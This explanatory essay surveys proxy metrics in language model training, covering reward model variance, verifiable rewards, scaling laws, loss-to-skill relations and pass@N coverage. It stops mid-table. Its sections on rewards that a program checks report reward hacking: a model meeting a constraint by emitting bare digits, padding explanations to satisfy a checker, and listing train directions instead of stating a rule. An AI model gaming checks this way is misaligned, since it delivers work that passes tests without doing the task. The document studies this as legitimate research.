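*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning depends on the distances between them. If a policy writes two answers equally often, scores of 1 and 0 push it toward the better answer a hundred times as hard as scores of 0.51 and 0.50, although both pairs are in the right order. The paper proves that training must be slow when the reward varies little across the answers the policy is likely to give.

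They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a strong reward model as the truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. Some of these compare as follows, with all rewards on a common scale:

| Reward model | Variance of reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
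|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward made no ranking errors, but the policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative sign means little, because there were only a few reward models and the team built one of them to be accurate but improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy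 mattered more as training went on. When policies were trained on a learned reward, the true reward leveled off sooner than when they were trained on the true reward itself, and it sometimes fell.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well reward models pick the right answer from several. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with results when each model chose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests.

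Reinforcement learning with 17 reward models was less predictable. The policy's average score on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to roughly 60 with any decent reward model, whether that model scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark. But the gains were much smaller when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, and some of the benchmark's top scorers hardly helped. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from what it already writes than choosing the best of 16 responses can. The reported scores also come from the best checkpoint in each run, which would hide a decline later in training.

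### Rewards that a program checks

When a program can check the answer, developers don't need a reward model, but the check is still a proxy if it covers only part of what they want. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied requests with an added constraint, such as including exactly five numbers. The program checks whether the reply meets the constraint but not whether it answers the request. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number constraint by replying with little more than the digits 0 to 4. Three AI judges rated that reply 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

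The team then used such checks as the reward for five model setups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and evaluated the results on a separate benchmark. The average share of constraints met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while an AI judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraint before training. The judge is itself a proxy, but the drop in the smallest model's average answer length, from 485 tokens to 152, supports the lower ratings. Publicly released OLMo 3 models also met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers after reinforcement learning.

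When the KL penalty was strong enough for the smallest model to keep its original quality, the share of constraints the model met rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

The team also tried rewarding answers that the original model found likely given the request alone, which amounts to rewarding low cross-entropy. The loss per token fell from 1.50 to 0.68 nats, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, because the model had learned to write long, repetitive answers that were easy to predict. A bonus worked when it was limited to answers whose likelihood fell between that of the original model's answer with the constraint and that of its answer without it. Answers above this range got no reward. Across the five setups, this raised the share of constraints met to 34.64% and kept quality at 4.59. More than half of the gain in constraints met was lost, but much of that gain had come from answers that barely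 addressed the request.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The team therefore knew the true score of every explanation without needing a judge.

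They then trained on flawed checkers. One gave credit whenever the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When they trained on the true score instead, it rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

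Other flaws had different effects:

| Checker | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Uses an outdated program with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |

The outdated checker gave many wrong scores but still ranked most explanations correctly, and it did no harm. The checker that scored only the decision gave almost every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Rewarding padded explanations did damage again in all ten runs with different software and models, clearly in seven, but less than half as much as in the original experiment.

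Researchers disagree about how much a checker's errors matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites one experiment in which training with a noisy checker came within a point of training with a clean one, and others in which training amplified the exploitation of errors. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. As with weak labels, a model can learn systematic errors because they repeatedly reward the same trick. In *Wrong the Same Way*, exploitation increased as errors were shared across more prompts, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trick. Models were supposed to find a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east." Those trained on automatically checked rewards instead listed each train's direction, and the checker accepted the list.

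### Postponing the decline

The evidence partly supports the reply that this decline comes from poor rewards, which developers can improve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger reward models and more comparisons both led to a higher gold reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with AI graders and tested it on HealthBench, an independent benchmark. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the score had reached 0.316 and was still rising at the last checkpoint. Because the run ended there, it is unclear whether the stronger grader prevented a decline or only delayed it.

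A developer can also train an ensemble of reward models and give each answer a cautious combined score, such as the lowest score from any of them. An answer then gains nothing if only one model overrates it. In experiments with a gold reward model, ensembles reduced overoptimization even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But reward models trained on the same comparisons can all favor long answers, and combining their scores won't remove that bias.

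Fresh labels address the changing answers directly. After some training, the developer collects comparisons of the policy's new answers, fits a new reward model and continues. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' formula for $k$ equal rounds becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

This stretches the curve by a factor of $k$ in both directions. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one round peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and four rounds would peak at 5.4 when $d$ is 10.9. The curve still has a peak however many rounds there are, but the formula must fail for very large $k$, since no one expects endless gains from ever shorter rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also warns that comparing average rewards can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most, so it compares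 the full distribution of scores from each round's reward model with the gold model's.

Simply adding labels brings slow progress. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among answers whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

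$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A developer should therefore let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Beyond that, the labels contain no information to justify further optimization. In the most favorable case, with $p = 1$, doubling the limit that 600 comparisons allow would take about a trillion.

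They checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. The returns therefore clearly diminish, though the exact form of the curve is uncertain. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers without training a policy, and they used no human labels.

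A developer can also use true labels to check the reward during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a correction that uses correctness labels for a sample of the model's answers. In a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell, the correction reversed the fall. The correction works only where someone can still tell which answers are correct.

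## Pretraining loss and task performance

Few developers can afford to build every candidate model at full size, so they try out ideas on small models and usually compare the pretraining losses. A model can't lower this loss by writing something that a reward model overrates, because the loss scores its predictions of text that already exists. But better predictions of text may not bring better performance on tasks. The case for relying on pretraining loss has three steps:

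1. Loss falls predictably as models and training runs grow.
2. Models with equal loss have equal skills.
3. The best recipe is therefore the one that reaches any given loss most cheaply.

A recipe is everything a developer decides about a model apart from its scale, such as architecture, training settings and data. If the argument is right, a recipe that reaches a loss of 2.1 nats with half the usual compute also produces a model with the skills that come with that loss.

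### How predictably loss falls

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They wanted a scaling law that covers *over-training*, the common practice of training a small model on more text than would be optimal for the compute, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. With $C$ for the training compute and $m$ for the number of training tokens per parameter, their law is

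$$\mathcal{L}(C,m) = \epsilon + \left(a\,m^{\gamma} + b\,m^{-\gamma}\right)C^{-\gamma}$$

As before, $\epsilon$ is the loss that remains at any scale, and $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. The $a$ term dominates when the model is too small for its data, and the $b$ term when it has too little data for its size. The exponent of $C$ doesn't depend on $m$, so over-training multiplies the part of the loss above $\epsilon$ by a constant factor but doesn't change how fast that part shrinks with compute.

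The team fitted a scaling law to a few small runs and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. The large run took 300 times as much compute as the small runs combined, not counting a search over 435 models to find good settings. The law became unreliable at 5 tokens per parameter. It also often mispredicted the loss on computer code for models trained on filtered English web text.

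Good settings matter because badly tuned small models can hide or distort the scaling law. As Lourie and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the two most influential scaling studies disagreed about whether parameters should grow much faster than data or at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to choices of method that mostly affect small models.

Even a well-fitted law is uncertain far from its data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near those sizes but diverged at much larger ones because each sample gave a different estimate of $\epsilon$.

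The usual scaling law predicts only the loss at the end of a run. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends it to earlier points, with the same exponent for the loss after any fixed fraction of training. The paper also cites scaling laws for many data mixtures, architectures and optimizers. So the loss of one well-tuned recipe is predictable over a wide range of scales. It is harder to predict which of two recipes will have the lower loss at a much larger scale, because small errors in the two curves can reverse their order.

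### Whether equal loss means equal skill

Because pretraining loss is an average, two models could have the same loss and still differ on exam questions.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found little sign of such differences. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets, from trivia to mathematical word problems. On each dataset, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss. The same was true of 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models mostly agreed, except that early in training the largest one did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

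The rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.80 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to −0.996 on a trivia dataset. Loss and scores both improve during training, so they would correlate strongly within each run even if every model had its own curve. The overlap between models of different sizes is better evidence than these correlations that the models share one curve.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* provides further evidence. Its models, which had 14 to 600 million parameters, fell on a single curve whether they trained on the text once, repeated it, or added paraphrases written by another model. This held even for the loss on reference answers to harder tasks, where models this small score near chance. The paraphrases came from documents already in the training set, so the three strategies differed more in how they used the data than in what it contained.

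Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what determines the curve. For more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared the loss on ordinary text, $L_x$, with the loss on the right answers to test questions, $L_y$. The two followed a *loss-to-loss* law:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that the recipe can reach on each kind of text, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the recipe at a time and looked at whether the new models stayed on the old curve:

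| Change to the recipe | Shift in the curve |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Substantial |
| Tokenizer | Moderate |
| Architecture | Slight |
| Model size, context length, optimizer settings | Negligible |

Architecture had a surprisingly small effect, given that the comparison included both Llama, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text very differently. Removing duplicate documents from a corpus was the only data change that made no difference.

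This is weaker than showing that equal loss means equal skill, because $L_y$ is itself a loss. Mamba followed the law on two benchmarks where its accuracy never rose above chance. The models the team trained itself had at most 420 million parameters. *Nexus* (2026) and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also describe exceptions to the rule, in which models with the same or similar pretraining loss perform differently on later tasks.

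### Skills that appear below a certain loss

On eight of Du and colleagues' datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and a set of math word problems in English and in Chinese translation. The shared threshold is less surprising because these are two kinds of test, each in two languages.

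Researchers call an ability *emergent* if large models have it and small ones don't. Du and colleagues redefine it in terms of loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A scaling law then shows at what size it should appear. Suppose that with a fixed amount of data, a model with $N$ parameters has a loss of

$$\mathcal{L}(N) = 1.8 + \left(\frac{10^7}{N}\right)^{0.25}$$

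These constants are invented. The loss is 2.36 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.12 for one with a billion, and it falls below 2.2 at about 390 million. The test score starts to rise at that size, although the loss shows no unusual change there.

Other researchers had argued that emergence is an illusion created by right-or-wrong scoring, which gives no credit for partial progress. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the models gave the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only toward 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

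This doesn't quite settle the dispute. The probability of the right option starts at about 25% in their results, so it appears to be a share of the probability given to the four options. That share stays the same if a model gives the right answer steadily more probability but the wrong options gain just as much. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, the loss on right answers did fall smoothly while accuracy was still at chance. The sudden change may be in the model's preference for the right option over the wrong ones.

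Thresholds make forecasting difficult because scores from models above the threshold loss contain no information about what happens below it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models graded amounts of help with each task. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that score near zero without any. A law fitted to both scale and help can then predict the unaided accuracy of larger models, whereas a law fitted only to the smaller models' unaided scores overestimated it. The paper suggests such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when models will acquire dangerous capabilities.

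### Forecasting accuracy from loss

A *downstream scaling law* predicts performance on tasks instead of loss. Gadre and colleagues did this by first predicting a model's loss and then converting it into an error rate:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\mathcal{L}) = c - k\,e^{-g\mathcal{L}}$$

Here $c$, $k$ and $g$ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential grows and the error rate drops. They used this formula to predict how a 6.9-billion-parameter model would do after training on each of their three corpora, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The table gives the size of the mistake as a percentage of the true error rate, so predicting 40% when the truth is 50% counts as a 20% mistake:

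| Task | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

The average is predictable even though most individual tasks aren't, presumably because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. The 0.05% error was probably lucky, since it grew to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit. The 17 tasks were also favorable, because the team kept only those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by at least 10 points.

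Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks in the same testbed and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, alternately rose and fell, jumped suddenly after a flat stretch, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models and may not hold for others. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project and found that some trends changed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in the first project but improved steadily in the second, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in the second project because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiment rather than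 the skill, but it is still a problem for developers, who have to forecast from one particular experiment.

Some forecasts of performance on single tasks do work. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that uses small runs, with about 1% of the final run's compute, to predict the loss on a task's correct answers and then converts that loss into accuracy. The paper also cites a law that predicts accuracy directly from compute once models score above chance.

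### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and pretraining loss contains little information about how the model divides probability among wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The evaluator divides the probability the model gives each option by the total for all the options, and counts the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

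Here is an invented question with four options, answered by models of increasing size:

| Training compute | Probability of the right option | Loss on it (nats) | Probabilities of the wrong options | Right option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 40% | Right |
| 10× | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 | 40% | Wrong |
| 100× | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 40% | Right |

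The loss on the correct option falls steadily, but that option's share of the total probability given to the answer options doesn't change. Whether the model answers correctly depends on whether one wrong option gets most of the remaining probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on twelve benchmarks with five model families. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right option. It was that high for only 40% of questions when they divided the right option's probability by the total probability of all the options, and for fewer still when they scored answers as right or wrong.

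Part of the last drop is automatic, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely, even if it changes only once, from wrong to right. But the fall from 90% to 40% happens before answers are scored as 0 or 1, so it must come from the wrong options. Using the Brier score doesn't avoid this problem, because it also depends on the wrong options.

These fluctuations need not cancel out over many questions as random errors do. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them has enough to beat the right option, and there may be no opposite change on another question. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a good forecast would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as models grow, but for a given probability of the right option,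 the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether such forecasts are feasible.

### Rising loss with rising accuracy

The gap between a model's loss on right and wrong options also explains why some overfitted models in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* kept improving on benchmarks. One was an ordinary language model with a billion parameters, trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens of text. After its validation loss began to rise, its loss on the right options of multiple-choice questions rose too, but its loss on the wrong options rose faster, so the gap kept widening.

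The paper suggests that repetition makes the model overconfident about some pieces of text. Overconfidence about unimportant words may do little harm when the model writes its own answers.

Repetition still hurt performance. After training 96 times on a billion tokens, ordinary models with 8 billion parameters scored worse than those with 1 billion. On programming tasks, scores typically began to fall well after the validation loss had begun to rise. A developer who sees the validation loss rise should therefore test the model on tasks before concluding that it has got worse.

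These results seem to conflict with *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, where models trained on repeated text stayed on the same curve as the others. Tuning probably explains the difference. The models in that paper were trained with the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss. This would have limited overconfidence, so the runs may never have reached the stage where loss and accuracy diverge.

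### How the validation text can reverse a comparison

Most of the evidence so far that models with equal loss are equally skilled comes from models trained on the same data. To compare models trained on different data, a developer has to measure their losses on the same text, and the result can depend on which text the developer chooses.

Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. They measured the losses on held-out text from C4 and then on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. For each task, they looked at which models scored higher at the same loss:

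| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 models better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama models better | C4 models better |

The models and their task scores were the same in both columns, and only the text used to measure the loss changed. A probable reason is that RedPajama includes a lot of code, while C4 is filtered web text with very little of it. A model trained on C4 predicts code badly, so if it has the same loss on code as a RedPajama model, it is probably stronger in other ways.

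Validation loss can also be a misleading guide to choosing training data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* compared models trained on web text of low, medium and high quality, using the same validation text for all of them. Benchmark scores improved substantially with quality, but the models trained on medium-quality text had the lowest validation loss.

### Choosing an architecture and choosing data

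Lourie and colleagues reconcile the two bodies of evidence by noting that equal loss means equal skill as long as the pretraining data stays the same, but that changing the data changes the relation between loss and skill.

With fixed data, a developer can use loss to choose a recipe without being able to forecast any skill. Suppose a skill appears at a loss of 2.2, and recipe A reaches 2.2 with half as much compute as recipe B. Recipe A then produces the skill at half the cost, and it doesn't matter whether the scores below 2.2 rise smoothly or erratically. The irregular curves on 28 of the 46 tasks therefore rule out simple forecasts, but they don't rule out this comparison. (On a task where scores get worse as the loss falls, the better recipe only gets to the bad scores sooner.)

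The reasoning fails if the two recipes use different data. Suppose the skill appears at a loss of 2.2 with recipe A's data but at 2.4 with recipe B's, measured on the same validation text. Recipe B may reach 2.4 before recipe A reaches 2.2. It would then acquire the skill first even if its loss were higher at every level of compute.

Lourie and colleagues tested the method on a question about the transformer architecture that had taken the field almost three years to settle. Transformers contain *normalization layers*, which keep the signals inside the network at a stable scale. The original design put them after each block of computation (post-norm), while later designs put them before it (pre-norm). The team trained hundreds of models of each kind with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. They first checked that both kinds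 fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss, using tasks easy enough for small models, and then compared the losses. Pre-norm, which most developers now use, was easier to tune and had the better scaling law over the sizes they tested.

The extrapolation was less clear. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger size when the team gave each design its own $\epsilon$, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one value. The team also knew the accepted answer beforehand, so the case shows that the method can recover a known result, which is easier than settling an open question.

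*LLMs on the Line* found that a new tokenizer shifts the curve moderately, although Lourie and colleagues cite it as evidence that equal loss means equal skill even when the tokenizer changes. It is therefore safer to hold the tokenizer fixed as well as the data. Testing on easy tasks can't show whether two architectures would acquire a harder skill at the same loss, because small models of both kinds would still perform at chance on the harder task.

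A developer choosing training data needs more than one loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) uses losses on separate validation sets to predict benchmark accuracy for different mixtures of training data. An accurate fit required more than 200 validation sets. The compute required is still manageable because every checkpoint of a small run provides another set of losses with matching benchmark scores, but getting those scores requires testing the models on the benchmark tasks.

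## Average loss and the rare correct answer

Most of the tests described so far give a model one try at each question, but developers often give it many. A coding model can write a hundred programs, and a test suite can find one that works. Reinforcement learning also samples many answers and makes the successful ones more likely. In both cases, the model may only need to get the right answer once in a hundred tries, and the average loss barely reflects whether it can.

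Suppose every answer in a dataset is 1,000 tokens long, and 1% of the prompts are hard. On each hard prompt, a model gives the only right answer a probability of 1 in 100. If further training lowers that probability to 1 in a million, the total loss on each of those answers rises by 9.2 nats. Averaged over all the tokens in the dataset, the increase is about 0.00009 nats, which a tiny improvement on the other prompts would offset. But the chance of getting the right answer to a hard prompt at least once in 100 tries falls from 63% to 0.01%.

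### Pass@N and best-of-N

*Pass@N* (often written pass@k) is the chance that at least one of $N$ sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-s)^N$$

The score for a set of problems is the average over the problems. Here are two invented models on two problems:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
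|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 70% | 99.7% |

Model A is better for someone who will take the first answer, and model B for someone who can check ten.

Nobody knows $s$ for a real model, so evaluators sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $N$ contains at least one of them:

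$$\text{pass@}N \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

With four samples, one of them right, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model or another scorer picks one of N sampled answers. Accuracy equals pass@N if the scorer always picks a correct answer when there is one, and is lower otherwise. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may therefore gain little from a high pass@100.

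Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes answering correctly. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer, compared with 0.8% if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time.

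### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure of how much of the data a model misses. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ in the data, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the probability that the model assigns an answer drawn from the data at least $N$ times less probability than the data does. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

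The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio. The coverage profile measures how often that logarithm is at least $\ln N$, so it describes the upper tail of the logarithm's distribution. On the same data, a model with a lower divergence also has a lower cross-entropy.

The average and the tail can favor different models. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

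| Answer | Probability in the data | Model A | Ratio for A | Model B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.0499 | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

Model A has a divergence of 0.050 nats and model B has one of 0.076, so A has the lower loss. But at $N = 50$, A misses 1% of the data and B misses none. If only the third answer is right, 100 tries will include it 1% of the time with A and 63% of the time with B.

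Chen and colleagues proved that the success of best-of-N depends on coverage. For example, if a model misses 3% of the data at $N = 100$, then 921 samples and a perfect scorer bring its success rate to within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of the data's own answers. If a model misses 10% of the data at $2N$, there is some task on which best-of-N falls at least 5 points short of that accuracy. The guarantee is weaker when right answers are rare in the data. If only a tenth of the data's answers are right, the 3% that the model misses could include 30% of the right ones.

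### What a low divergence guarantees

A low divergence does limit how much a model can miss:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\ln(N/e)} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\ln N - 1}$$

Each missed answer has a log-ratio of at least $\ln N$, so if the mean is small, only a few answers can be missed. The 1 in the denominator accounts for answers to which the model assigns too much probability, because their log-ratios are negative and lower the mean.

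For a divergence of 5 nats and $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is 5/(6.91 − 1) = 0.85, so the model could miss up to 85% of the data's answers. The bound is this weak even though 5 nats spread over a 1,000-token answer is only 0.005 nats per token. Guaranteeing that the model misses at most 10% at the same $N$ would require a divergence below 0.6 nats for the whole answer. A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much, because Chen and colleagues found pairs of distributions that come close to it.

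The bound gets worse for longer answers because the divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except on 1% of prompts, where it loses 2 extra nats on every token. The average divergence is 0.2 nats for 10-token answers and 20 nats for 1,000-token answers. At $N = 1{,}000$ the model misses 1% of the answers in both cases, because a missed answer counts once, no matter how improbable the model makes it. When Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths of three different lengths through graphs, the final divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not get worse.

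They also proved that ordinary training favors good coverage even when the divergence stays large. Every training answer that a model misses adds at least $\ln N$ to its excess loss, so a model that misses many can't have the lowest loss. This result assumes that the model can represent the data's distribution and that training finds the exact minimum. For a simplified language model, they showed that plain gradient descent can still make coverage worsen with length, and that rescaling the gradients fixes this.

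### When coverage worsens as the loss falls

A model that can't fit all its data may lose coverage as its loss improves. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, each graph had four valid paths, and a rule about odd and even numbers determined which one appeared in the data. The path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The model could in principle have worked out from the graph which rule applied, but this was too hard for it to learn. During training, the divergence fell steadily, while coverage improved at first and then got worse.

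A simplified calculation shows why. If the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, all it can choose is how often to follow each rule:

| Tries that follow the common rule | Divergence (nats) | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

Lowering the loss moves the model from the first row to the second, which improves its results when it gets one try but worsens them when it gets eight. The team designed the task to produce this conflict, so the experiment can't show how common it is, but they cite an earlier study in which pass@N also got worse as pretraining continued.

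A developer can't calculate the coverage profile of an ordinary language model, because nobody knows the true probabilities in the data. Chen and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints with each other in a *tournament*. For each pair, they count the held-out answers to which one checkpoint gives at least $N$ times less probability than the other. A checkpoint's score is its worst result against any other, and the lowest score wins. With 100 held-out answers, the counts might be:

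| Checkpoint | Missed compared with early | Missed compared with middle | Missed compared with late | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | – | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Middle | 1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Late | 8 | 7 | – | 8 |

The middle checkpoint wins the tournament even if the late one has the lowest average loss. In the graph experiment, the tournament chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. The tournament needs only the probabilities each checkpoint gives to held-out answers, so it takes little more compute than measuring the loss. But it can't detect an answer that every candidate misses. It also penalizes a checkpoint for giving little probability to a solution as worded in the data, even if the checkpoint often reaches the same result in other words.

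### Robot policies with similar success rates

Coverage is only one reason checkpoints that look equally good can respond differently to further training, but a robotics study measured its effect quite directly. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained policies to imitate demonstrations of tasks such as threading and tidying away a mug. They measured pass@N by resetting a simulator to the same starting position and running the policy $N$ times. The larger $N$ was, the earlier in training pass@N peaked. Later training made the policies more reliable from positions they could already handle, but rare successes from harder positions disappeared.

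They then compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that had similar pass@1 but higher pass@N for large $N$. In one test they collected the same number of runs from each checkpoint, added the successful runs to the demonstrations and trained a new policy:

| Task | Source of the added runs | Pass@1 of the new policy | Pass@32 of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
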